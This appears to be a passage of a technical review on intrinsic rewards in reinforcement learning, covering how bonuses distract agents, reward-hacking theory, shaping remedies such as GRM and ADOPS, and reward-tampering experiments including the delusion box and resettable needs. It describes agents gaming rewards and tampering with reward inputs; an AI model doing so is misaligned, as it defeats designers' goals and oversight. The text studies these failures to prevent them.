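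Nine of the 20 rewards produced agents that never turned or turned in only one direction. These rewards could favour monotonous behaviour, but Kutscher and colleagues trained each agent only once, so in some cases the learning algorithm may have failed to optimise the reward.

DIAYN's success with flies is compatible with its poor performance in Viteri and colleagues' example, because a set of skills can vary as much as a group of flies does without any skill seeking out the most informative action. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that evolution may spread different exploration strategies across a population, with each fly mostly using one. A designer with only one robot would need that robot to explore by itself.

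## How an added intrinsic reward pulls an agent off its task

The simulated flies had no task to neglect, but an agent given both a task reward and an intrinsic reward can neglect its task to pursue the intrinsic reward, even when that reward is small. This happened with the agent that stayed beside a display.

Suppose an agent is one step from a goal. Reaching the goal gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. Staying away gives an intrinsic reward of 0.02 per step, already scaled by β. At γ = 0.99, staying away forever is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, twice as much as reaching the goal, so the best policy never finishes the task. Any intrinsic reward above 1 − γ = 0.01 per step, or 1% of the goal reward, makes staying away the better choice.

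If the goal is d steps away and the agent earns nothing on the way, the break-even payment is (1 − γ)·γ^(d−1):

| Steps to the goal | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.0037 | 0.0009 |
| 500 | 0.00007 | 0.0006 |

A more patient agent is easier to distract near the goal, because it values an endless stream of small intrinsic rewards more, but harder to distract far from the goal, because it also values the distant goal more.

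An intrinsic reward of at most R per step is worth at most βR/(1 − γ) in total. The undated essay *Goal Hijacking* points out that a designer could in principle set the goal's reward high enough to exceed this. But the designer would need to know roughly how far away the goal is, which is often unknown when the reward is sparse.

A bonus that shrinks with repeated visits delays the agent for only a limited time within an episode. Suppose the agent receives 0.02/√N for its Nth visit to the square next to the goal, and each step of waiting delays the goal's reward, which lowers its value by 0.01. The first three visits earn 0.02, 0.014 and 0.012, and the fourth only offsets the loss, so the agent waits about three steps and then finishes. If it can wander among a thousand squares, each with its own count, it could put off the goal for thousands of steps. The delay eventually disappears if the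 counts carry over between episodes, but it recurs in every episode if they reset.

The 1/√N bonus shrinks with each visit, but its sum grows without limit and reaches about 199 after 10,000 visits. *Goal Hijacking* recommends fading bonuses on the ground that their total is finite, so its reasoning doesn't apply here. The delay still ends, because each new bonus eventually becomes smaller than what the agent loses by waiting.

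*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) calls this delay "procrastinating" and derives a similar condition for a bonus of α/n on the nth visit to a square within an episode. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, each step of waiting lowers the discounted goal reward by up to 0.005, so standing still increases the agent's total return through the fourth visit. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, standing still doesn't increase the return at all when the goal is near.

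### Why a small weight is not a guarantee

These examples suggest choosing a β small enough to be safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show why that is harder than it sounds. They call two rewards hackable, over a given set of policies, if some pair of policies π and π′ has

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, switching policies can improve one return while reducing the other. A tie under either reward doesn't count.

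"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning them is worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, but the robot's reward is 1 for each room. If rooms can't be partly cleaned, the robot's reward and the owner's are unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on one reward and lower on the other. If the kitchen is worth 3, they become hackable, because the robot gets more reward for cleaning the other two rooms than for cleaning the kitchen alone, while the owner gets 2.5 instead of 3.

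Even the safe version is no longer safe if the robot can choose at random. A policy with a 90% chance of cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1.8 to the owner and earns the robot 0.9. Always cleaning only the attic is worth 1 to the owner and earns the robot 1, so the robot now earns more from the policy that is worse for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the set of policies allows small changes to the probability of every action, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them ranks all the policies as equal. This is because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Unless the two returns always rise and fall together, or one of them never changes, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. Restricting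 the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because those sets still allow such a change.

Here, the two rewards are the task reward, r_ext, and the sum r_ext + β·r_int. For every positive β, the pair is hackable unless the sum is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the task reward does. Lowering β reduces the number of disagreements between the two rankings but does not eliminate them.

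The result is less strict for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a small environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a set always has an unhackable reward with a different ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. A small enough β is also safe on a finite set, but it may have to be tiny. Suppose one policy takes 100 steps to reach a goal worth 1 and another takes 101. At γ = 0.99, their task returns differ by only 0.0037. An intrinsic reward of up to 1 per step can add up to a discounted total of 100, so β must be below about 0.00004 to guarantee that the two policies stay in the right order.

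The theorem assumes a finite environment and a fixed reward for each state and action, whereas most intrinsic rewards change as the agent learns. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking in practice, because the policies on which the two rewards disagree may be ones that training never reaches. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical standard, under which a trained policy is hacking if it does worse on the true goal than a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving for a self-driving car. For an intrinsic bonus, an obvious reference is an agent trained on the task reward alone.

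### Three bonuses in five grid worlds

Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues made this comparison in *Minding Motivation* (2025), using MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 squares in front of it and is rewarded only for finishing, with a larger reward for finishing sooner. The researchers tested a count bonus of 1/√N, a reward for the entropy of the agent's own action choices, and the prediction error in action-based features from Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module. They ran every combination ten times and tuned β by hand for each.

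The bonuses helped most where the plain agent was unreliable. In DoorKey-8x8, where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door to reach the goal, the plain agent failed in two of its ten runs and averaged about 0.78. The agents with a count or curiosity bonus reached the maximum of about 0.95, but the entropy agent also failed twice. In RedBlueDoors, where the agent must open two doors in the right order, the plain agent failed twice, while the count and curiosity agents succeeded in every run. In the larger DoorKey-16x16, the count agent learned the task in four runs and the plain agent in none.

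In FourRooms, where the start and goal are random, all three bonuses lowered the average return, though the count bonus did so only slightly. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest that the bonuses distracted the agents, which spent too long searching inside rooms. This is the study's best evidence of reward hacking, but it is incomplete. The agents with bonuses covered about as much of the grid as the plain agent, and the researchers don't report whether these agents earned more total training reward. If they didn't, the fall in returns was a learner failure rather than reward hacking.

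The researchers also measured how differently the trained agents moved. They let each agent run for 5,000 steps, recorded the share of time it spent on each square, and added up the absolute differences from the plain agent's shares. The result ranges from 0, for identical shares, to 2, for agents that never visit the same squares. Half the figure is the share of time that one agent would have to spend elsewhere to match the other. The second figure in each cell is for the same bonus with Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), a correction meant to leave the best policies unchanged:

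| Bonus | DoorKey-8x8 | Empty | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.40 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.72 | 0.50 / 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
| Curiosity | 0.31 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.63 |

These figures don't show how much hacking occurred, because Villalobos-Arias and colleagues don't report the divergence between two plain agents. They could easily differ, since several routes can be almost equally good and some plain runs failed altogether. The plain agent is also a poor standard of correct behaviour. In RedBlueDoors, the researchers judged the count and curiosity agents' movements to be closer to ideal than the plain agent's, so part of their divergence was an improvement.

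The highest figure, 0.99, shows the problem clearly. The entropy bonus in RedBlueDoors had a β of only 0.000001. With six actions, it always added less than 0.0002 to the return, whereas delaying the goal by one step lowers the return by nearly 0.01. The best policy for the combined reward would therefore still have finished the task promptly. The entropy agent learned a poor policy that seemed to ignore the blue door, which looks much more like a failure of the learner than a result of the bonus being worth pursuing.

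### Fading the weight

The simplest remedy is to lower β over time, as Zahedi and colleagues suggested for predictive information, until it reaches zero and the agent learns from the task reward alone. Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES) lowers β linearly.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested this schedule on *Montezuma's Revenge* with random network distillation (RND), setting β to reach zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its performance fell rapidly as the halfway point approached and never recovered. It needed the bonus to keep finding the task rewards it was supposed to learn from. A slower schedule might have worked better, but would have left less time for training on the task reward alone.

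In a wider test on 61 Atari games, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) found in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* that gradually reducing β generally worked better than keeping it constant. But the best schedule varied, and a fixed schedule can't respond to what the agent has or hasn't found. In *Carnival*, their adaptive method increased the relative weight on the bonus late in training, just as the score jumped.

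### Separate estimates and separate policies

Another approach is to train a separate critic, a network that estimates future return, for each reward. This makes each return easier to track and allows different discount factors. But the rewards still compete if the agent adds the two estimates to choose its actions. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues used separate critics throughout, and their FourRooms agents still did worse than the plain agent.

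An agent can use one policy to explore and another to do the task, as in the work of Keller and colleagues. The task policy then has no incentive to chase the intrinsic reward, but the exploring policy's data may include little of what the task policy would encounter.

Chen and colleagues tested a version that penalises the exploring policy for straying from the task policy. Measured against an agent trained on the task reward alone, this version did no better than a single policy trained on both rewards, and it did far worse in the games where RND helped most. Its average score, normalised by the task-only agent's results, was 1.5, compared with 427 for the single policy, though a few games with enormous gains dominate these averages. The exploring policy may have done worse because the penalty kept it close to a task policy that had not yet found anything.

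### Constraining the task return

Chen and colleagues' own method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), makes the designer's priority explicit. Ideally, the agent would

maximise J_ext(π) + J_int(π), subject to J_ext(π) = the highest possible J_ext

so the intrinsic reward could only choose among policies that are already best for the task. The highest possible task return is unknown, so EIPO uses a second policy as a stand-in:

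1. A task policy trains on the task reward alone, and a mixed policy trains on (1 + α)·r_ext + r_int. Raising α has the same effect as lowering β.
2. The policies take turns. While one collects experience, the other trains on it. This saves data but requires the two to behave similarly.
3. If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task policy, α rises. If it earns more, α falls.

In a simple test, the goal was at the top of a map, and randomly placed dots along a corridor at the bottom kept producing intrinsic reward. An agent with ordinary RND stayed with the dots and did worse than an agent with no intrinsic reward. An agent trained with EIPO favoured exploration until it found the goal, then shifted toward the task.

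Chen and colleagues used at least five runs per Atari game to estimate the probability that one method would outscore another. Ordinary RND beat the task-only agent with a probability of 0.49, so its gains and losses roughly cancelled out across the games. EIPO's probability of winning was 0.65 against the task-only agent and 0.59 against the version with a fading weight. The researchers also tried several weights for RND in a smaller set of games, and none worked well in all of them.

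In the games where exploration mattered most, EIPO averaged 436 and RND with normalised task rewards averaged 427, a negligible difference given the wide variation. EIPO's main benefit was therefore avoiding the harm that bonuses do in easier games. Its gains were less consistent when the bonus was Pathak and colleagues' curiosity reward rather than RND.

EIPO can detect a loss only relative to what its task policy has achieved. If neither policy has found the goal, both earn zero, so there is no measured loss to push α up, even if the mixed policy spends all its time in front of a noisy television. The exact constraint would rule this out, but EIPO can only approximate it.

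### Shaping that cancels out

Potential-based shaping changes the reward itself so that the total can't favour the wrong policy. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999. The designer assigns each state a potential Φ(s), for example a higher one for states closer to the goal, and the agent receives an extra reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Forbes and colleagues recount how an agent riding a simulated bicycle, rewarded for moving toward a goal, learned to ride in small circles, collecting reward on each approach without ever reaching the goal. Potential-based shaping prevents this by subtracting as much reward for moving away as it gave for moving closer, after discounting.

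The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards over an episode:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. So do γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term except the last. After N steps, the total is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) doesn't depend on what the agent does. In an endless task with bounded potentials, the other term shrinks to zero. In an episode that ends, the designer has to set the final potential to zero, as Marek Grześ showed in 2017, or the agent could raise its return by finishing in a state with a high potential. The shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount. The same calculation works from any later state, so the best actions don't change.

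In the opening example, suppose the square next to the goal has a potential of 1. Finishing earns the task reward of 1 and a shaping reward of −1, for a total of 0. Staying earns 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 per step, or −1 in total. Finishing is still better by 1, as it would be without shaping. This shaping reward falls under the exception that Skalse and colleagues' theorem allows, because adding it leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged.

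### Paying the bonus back

Most intrinsic rewards don't have this form, because they depend on the agent's history as well as its current state. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to convert them, called Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its intrinsic reward as usual until the last step of the episode. At that step, PBIM subtracts F/γᵏ for each reward F received k steps earlier, which exactly cancels that reward after discounting.

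GRM generalises this by letting the designer choose when each reward is paid back, as long as the full amount is repaid once and never in advance. In the simplest version, repayment comes D steps later or at the end of the episode, whichever is sooner:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋D/γᴰ

The bonus vanishes immediately when D = 0, and GRM becomes PBIM when D is longer than the episode. Forbes and colleagues prove that both methods preserve the best policies if the intrinsic reward at each step doesn't depend on later actions. RND and prediction error meet this condition, but most empowerment rewards don't, because they depend partly on what the agent can do next.

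They tested these methods in DoorKey-8x8 with the α/n bonus described earlier. The table shows the average number of steps the trained agent took to finish an episode, with the millions of training steps it needed in brackets. The PBIM and GRM agents used a normalised version, which subtracts the average bonus so that the final step isn't always heavily penalised:

| Reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
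|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 35.9 (2.95) | Failed | Failed |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 (1.46) | 60.5 (2.88) | 62.0 (6.07) |
| PBIM | 36.4 (1.67) | 51.8 (1.67) | 51.2 (1.26) |
| GRM, D = 10 | 36.8 (1.85) | 37.1 (1.50) | 38.0 (1.19) |
| GRM, D = 1 | 36.9 (8.71) | 36.3 (2.62) | 37.5 (1.67) |

The plain bonus caused long delays in the two settings where, according to the arithmetic, waiting can increase the agent's reward. GRM removed nearly all the delay, and with D = 10 it also sped up learning in those settings. PBIM has the same guarantee but removed less than half of the delay, and without normalisation it failed in both settings. The researchers report variation among the 16 parallel copies that supplied each agent's experience, not among repeated training runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

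In a second environment, an agent had to walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal 13 steps away. It could learn this without an intrinsic reward, finding the best route in about 500 episodes. The normalised PBIM and GRM agents were about as fast, but the agent with unmodified RND took about 4,000 episodes. The researchers had deliberately kept the RND reward from fading, so the experiment tested resistance to distraction rather than typical use.

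### Why the best policy may still be hard to learn

A guarantee about the best policy does not determine how quickly an agent will find it. Before an agent has found any task reward, every policy it has tried has a task return of zero, and a bonus that cancels completely leaves those policies tied. An agent that could calculate the full return exactly would therefore gain nothing by exploring.

PBIM and GRM help only because real agents learn gradually. An agent learns about the immediate bonus before it learns about the later deduction that cancels it, and it explores in the meantime. Forbes and colleagues therefore see the delay as an advantage, but it creates a difficult trade-off. An agent that learns about the deduction too early stops exploring before it finds the goal, while one that learns too late keeps pursuing a bonus that is worth nothing overall. Late learning may explain why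 the PBIM agents in DoorKey still took over 50 steps.

A long delay also makes the offsetting penalty enormous. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for a bonus of 1 is 2.7 if the agent receives it 100 steps later and about 23,000 if it receives it 1,000 steps later. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where episodes can be very long, Forbes and colleagues found that PBIM agents never scored a point. They ran each version of PBIM only once, but the size of the penalty is a convincing explanation for the failure. GRM worked best with D = 1, yet both versions scored significantly lower than unmodified RND over ten runs. RND has its own distortions in this game, such as "dancing with skulls", but removing the incentive for them also removed much of RND's help with exploration.

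Villalobos-Arias and colleagues' results for GRM are just as mixed. Adding it to the count bonus raised the number of successful runs in DoorKey-16x16 from four to six, but lowered it in RedBlueDoors from ten to seven. The RedBlueDoors comparison doesn't isolate GRM's effect, because the researchers used a β of 1 without GRM and 0.1 with it. In FourRooms, the entropy bonus with GRM was the only combination that did not reduce the average return.

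GRM brought the agents' movements closer to the plain agent's in only five of the twelve comparisons in the divergence table. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to the best policies and allows agents to choose different ones when several are equally good. Training may also have been too short for the agents to reach the best policies. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues give its length as 20.48 million, 10 million and 2 million frames in different places, but their settings of 16 parallel environments, 128 frames per round and 1,000 rounds imply about 2.05 million.

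### Correcting only the harmful part

Forbes and colleagues designed Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) to avoid cancelling the whole bonus. It uses separate critics to estimate how good each action is for the task and for the intrinsic reward, and changes the bonus in only two cases:

- If an action is worse for the task than the current policy's average, but the bonus would make it look at least as good overall, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action looks slightly worse.
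- If an action is at least as good as average for the task, but the intrinsic reward would make it look worse overall, ADOPS raises the bonus until it looks equal.

Suppose an action is 0.1 worse than average for the task and 0.3 better than average for the intrinsic reward. Added together, these make the action look 0.2 better than average. ADOPS cuts the intrinsic advantage to just under 0.1, so the action still looks slightly worse than average. If the intrinsic advantage had been only 0.05, ADOPS would not have changed it.

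Unlike PBIM and GRM, ADOPS lets the total intrinsic return depend on what the agent does. It also works in tasks that never end. But its proof assumes that the critics' estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve. Early in training on a task with sparse rewards, the critics have learned very little, and a correction based on their estimates could discourage the action that leads to the first reward.

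A variant called ADOPES therefore starts with the unmodified bonus and phases in the correction during training. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, ADOPES had the best final score of all the methods and significantly outperformed unmodified RND over 20 runs (p = 0.038). The original ADOPS also averaged higher than RND, but the researchers don't report a significant difference between those two.

The evidence for ADOPES comes from one game, and a smaller weight on the bonus might have produced part of the improvement without any correction. ADOPES learned faster when Forbes and colleagues halved the starting weight, and they suspect that the standard weight for RND is too high. They did not run unmodified RND at half weight, so the size of this effect is unknown.

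## Tampering with the state that the reward reads

An agent that earns a bonus for visiting new places has to keep a record of where it has been. If one of its actions could erase that record, every place would count as new again, and the agent could keep collecting the bonus for the same places. This would be reward tampering, and most intrinsic rewards are vulnerable to it. A video game's score usually comes from a program that the player can't change, but an intrinsic reward depends on the agent's observations, world model, memory or simulated needs, which its ordinary actions keep changing.

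### Changing the function or changing its input

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of reward tampering. An agent tampers with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number, when it improperly alters that program or the feedback that trains it. For example, a game-playing agent might use a bug to rewrite the code that computes its score. An agent tampers with the input when it leaves the program unchanged but distorts the information the program receives, as a self-driving car would if it exploited a fault in its GPS receiver so that it appeared to have arrived.

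Everitt and colleagues illustrate both with a grid where an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, two tiles hold the reward values for diamonds and rocks, and stepping on a tile flips its value between −1 and +1. The policy that earns the most reward sets both values to +1 and then pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area. In the other version, the values are fixed, but the agent sees only four squares at a time, and stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The policy that earns the most reward fills all four squares with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area.

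A designer can discourage an agent from changing its reward function by making it judge its plans by the current function, so that it gains nothing by installing one that gives higher rewards. To discourage the agent from changing the function's input, the designer can base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. A car that knew about the GPS fault, for example, would know that it had not arrived. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea of basing rewards on beliefs to Bill Hibbard. This approach requires an agent with an accurate model of the world, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent without one will fail in much simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

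Basing the reward on beliefs works less well for an intrinsic reward, because the reward often measures the beliefs themselves. Everitt and colleagues remove the incentive to corrupt the agent's predictive model by having the agent plan as though it will always use its present model. But learning progress rewards changes to the model, so an agent that planned this way would expect no progress and have no reason to explore. Exact information gain may avoid this problem, because a Bayesian agent's probabilities can change while the rule for updating them stays fixed. Everitt and colleagues leave intrinsic objectives to future work.

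They also identify a natural limit on input tampering. If the agent chooses its actions from the same observations that determine its reward, falsifying those observations makes it less able to act. This limit is absent when the reward depends on something the agent doesn't need for navigation, such as simulated hunger.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau asked in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) what different agents would do with complete control over their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent sends the box a program, the box runs it on the world's output, and the agent sees the result. The idealised agents consider every computer program that could be generating their observations and discard those that don't fit.

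| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal in its observations | Shows itself the highest reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching observations that count as the goal, as soon as possible | Shows itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
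| Knowledge-seeking | The share of possible worlds it has ruled out | Doesn't use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to use it. If the highest possible reward is 1 and the agent expects an average of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box once it thinks the box is more than two-thirds likely to exist, if not sooner. It can also fake only its reward and keep observing the world. The prediction-seeking agent has to replace its observations, which cuts it off from the world as a dark room would, wherever it goes.

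The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing this way because it wrote the program. Suppose that 16 worlds are equally likely and all of them contain a box. If the agent programs the box to show only zeros, all 16 worlds predict zeros, so seeing them rules out none. If the agent instead makes a genuine observation for which half of the worlds predict one result and half predict another, it rules out eight. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proves that such an agent behaves optimally in the long run for certain ways of weighting the future.

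The argument holds only if the agent can work out what the box will show, which it cannot do for a button that switches a television to a random channel. Ring and Orseau avoid this problem by assuming that the world is a deterministic computer program, so every surprise reveals something about which program it is. If the world contained true randomness, each toss of a fair coin would rule out about half of the remaining programs, just as a useful fact might. An agent that measured its knowledge this way would have no use for the delusion box but could still watch a noisy television indefinitely.

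It also matters that the box alters only new observations. The ideal agent judges its knowledge from its complete history, so it can't bring back a possibility it has already ruled out. But a neural network can forget, and an agent that could cause this in its own network might earn a reward for relearning.

The conclusion is tentative even on its own assumptions, because Ring and Orseau offer "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. Their statement about knowledge covers an optimal agent that already knows which world it is in. They expect a learning agent to come to behave the same way, but they don't show this.

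### Needs that the agent can reset

In the delusion box, the agents tamper because tampering earns them the most reward, so a designer might limit how much reward tampering can earn. Metoyer's preprint *Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026) tests this with a homeostatic reward, which an agent gets for relieving needs that build up over time, as eating relieves hunger.

The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick something up and to open or close a door. Each need h lies between 0 and 1, starts every episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount at each step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while a pick-up or a change to a door empties the corresponding need. The agent's drive D is the sum of the squared needs, and its reward is the fall in the drive:

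D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

r_int = D before the step − D after the step

The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Picking up a key straight away reduces one need to zero and earns a reward of about 0.25. When the needs grow, the drive rises and the reward is negative.

Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Since the final drive can't be below zero, no policy can collect more than 0.75, with or without discounting. The terms cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, but here the final drive depends on what the agent does, so the reward can still change which policy is best.

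Metoyer then gave some agents a way to tamper. One of the seven actions in these environments normally does nothing, but for these agents it set all three needs to zero. This is input tampering, because the formula stays the same but the needs no longer reflect what the agent has done. Using the action on the first step earns the full 0.75. Later uses add almost nothing overall, because if the needs grow until the drive is 0.02, the agent loses 0.02 in reward as they grow, and the next use only restores it.

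The agents trained on two MiniGrid tasks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. In DoorKey-8x8, they had 640 steps to get through the locked door to the goal. In KeyCorridorS3R1, they had 270 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Success earned a reward of up to 1, which was higher the sooner the agent finished. A run counted as solved if the agent's success rate averaged at least 90% over the last tenth of training.

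The DoorKey results cover two growth rates, with and without normalisation, a step that rescales PPO's estimates of how good each action was within every small batch of experience. The last column shows the median share of steps on which the agents pressed the reset late in training:

| Growth per step | Normalisation | Solved without reset | Solved with reset | Steps spent on reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
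| 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9.6% |
| 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 27.0% |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18.9% |

In total, agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. They solved KeyCorridor in all 20 runs without the reset and in none of the 20 with it.

### Why this is a learner failure

An agent that doesn't finish the task earns at most 0.75 per episode, however often it presses. If it presses once and then follows a 17-step solution, the median length in DoorKey, it earns 0.75 for the press and, after discounting, about 0.82 for reaching the goal, minus a little as its needs grow. Metoyer checked this by replaying the shortest solutions to 200 layouts of each task. At every growth rate where agents had the reset, some solution with one or two presses earned at least 1.46 on every layout.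 The trained agents averaged about 0.7.

The check came after the experiments and used the whole map to find solutions, whereas the agents saw only a 7 × 7 patch. The agents without a reset still solved the task from that limited view, and an agent with a reset could have copied them by never pressing it. Solving the task was therefore possible for the agents with a reset, and it would have given them more reward. Metoyer calls the result wireheading, and the agents did use an action that tampers with the reward's input. But they scored badly on the total reward they were trained to increase, which makes this a learner failure rather than reward hacking.

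The press rates support this reading. At the slower growth rate, the trained agents pressed less often than the 14.3% of steps expected from choosing among seven actions at random. Their choices were almost random, with a policy entropy of 1.84 to 1.94 nats, where the maximum is 1.95. The agents fetched the key in most episodes (73–92%) but rarely opened the door (14–17%). Metoyer had labelled all 80 runs as tamperers because the agents pressed at least once per episode, but he concedes that the label mostly reflects episode length. His safer summary is that PPO failed to learn the task and its policy stayed diffuse.

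His explanation, which he did not test, is that random pressing should keep an agent's needs low and earn it most of the 0.75 before it has learned anything, since a random agent presses about 91 times in a full episode. The reward then mainly teaches the agent when to press, and these frequent small rewards obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training logs fit this account. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at some point, half of them within about 27,000 of the two million steps. Of the 77 that reached it and ended up failing, only seven had begun to learn the task before their success declined. Most seem to have reached the goal by chance and learned nothing from it.

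The failures may also have occurred because random pressing made the intrinsic reward too small to guide the agent. Without a reset, picking up the key and opening the door each give a reward of about 0.25, which guides the agent through the task. With needs growing at a rate of 1/160, picking up the key ten steps after a reset gives only 0.004. This loss of guidance could explain the failures with normalisation off, since agents trained on the task reward alone also failed there in all 20 runs. With normalisation on, the resettable reward must have done some further harm, because agents without any intrinsic reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, while those with a resettable one at the slower growth rate solved it in only one.

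### Charging for the reset

In a further set of DoorKey runs, with a growth rate of 1/160 and normalisation on, Metoyer subtracted a fixed cost for each press:

| Cost per press | Solved | Steps spent on reset | Average success over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 0.82 |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | 0% | 0.90 |

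A penalty of 0.1 per press was enough for the agents to learn the task in every run, although they learned it more slowly than they did without a reset. Metoyer calls this penalty modest, which it is compared with a goal reward of nearly 1. But it is heavy early in training, because a random agent that presses 91 times in an episode would lose 9.1. The designer must also be able to detect each press, and a designer who can do that could often disable the action instead.

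Pressing the reset would barely have helped an ideal policy, but the option to press was still enough to stop a learning agent from mastering the task. In a smaller version of the task that Metoyer solved exactly, pressing without a penalty was worth only 0.012 more than never pressing, and the best policy stopped using the reset once the penalty exceeded about 0.011.

Metoyer wrote down his predictions before each main round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. He had expected agents to keep pressing with a penalty of 0.1 and to solve the task in about three of 20 runs. He had also expected refilling needs to speed up learning, normalisation to increase repeated pressing, and more of the failing agents to learn part of the task before losing it.

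The other five failures concerned "farming", in which an agent drops the key and picks it up again to relieve the same need. A formula for the temptation to farm did not predict how often agents farmed. His rule also classed some agents as farmers when they were trained on a control reward given only once for each event, though replays showed them only prolonging their episodes. Starting agents near the goal early in training made no difference, which ruled out the explanation that farming begins because agents have not yet found the goal. With normalisation off, no agent farmed, even when bonuses were larger. Finally, 18 of 20 agents farmed in DoorKey at a growth rate of 1/30, but none was still farming in KeyCorridor at the end of training.

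Like the pressing, farming was a poor way to maximise even the intrinsic reward. It kept one need low while the other two rose close to their maximum, and the farmers whose behaviour Metoyer replayed had intrinsic returns of −1.54 to −1.27 per episode. Reporting so many failed predictions makes the study more credible, although readers must rely on his word for when he made them.

### A reward found by search

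A person designed that reward by hand, so a search over many rewards might have found a sturdier one, as Singh and colleagues' search did for the agent with the boxes. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tried this with four needs, each relieved by a different event: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and changing a door or opening a box. Each need had a weight in the drive, an amount of relief and a growth rate, so there were twelve numbers to choose. The evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES and a random search each tried 120 candidates, scored by the success rate averaged over training on two tasks, DoorKey-8x8 and UnlockPickup. This time, he published the full protocol before the search began.

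He then trained new agents on the best reward from each search, with 20 runs per task, and added a task that the search had never used. The table gives the average success over training:

| Reward | DoorKey-8x8 | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridorS3R2 (new task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |
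| Novelty within the episode | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Task only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The evolved reward clearly helped on the new task, although agents solved it in only 4 of 20 runs. With the hand-designed reward, they solved it in all 20, but in that task the only pick-up it rewarded was a key and the only door it rewarded was the locked one, so it contained knowledge of the solution. In UnlockPickup, where the hand-designed reward had no such advantage, it did far worse than the evolved reward.

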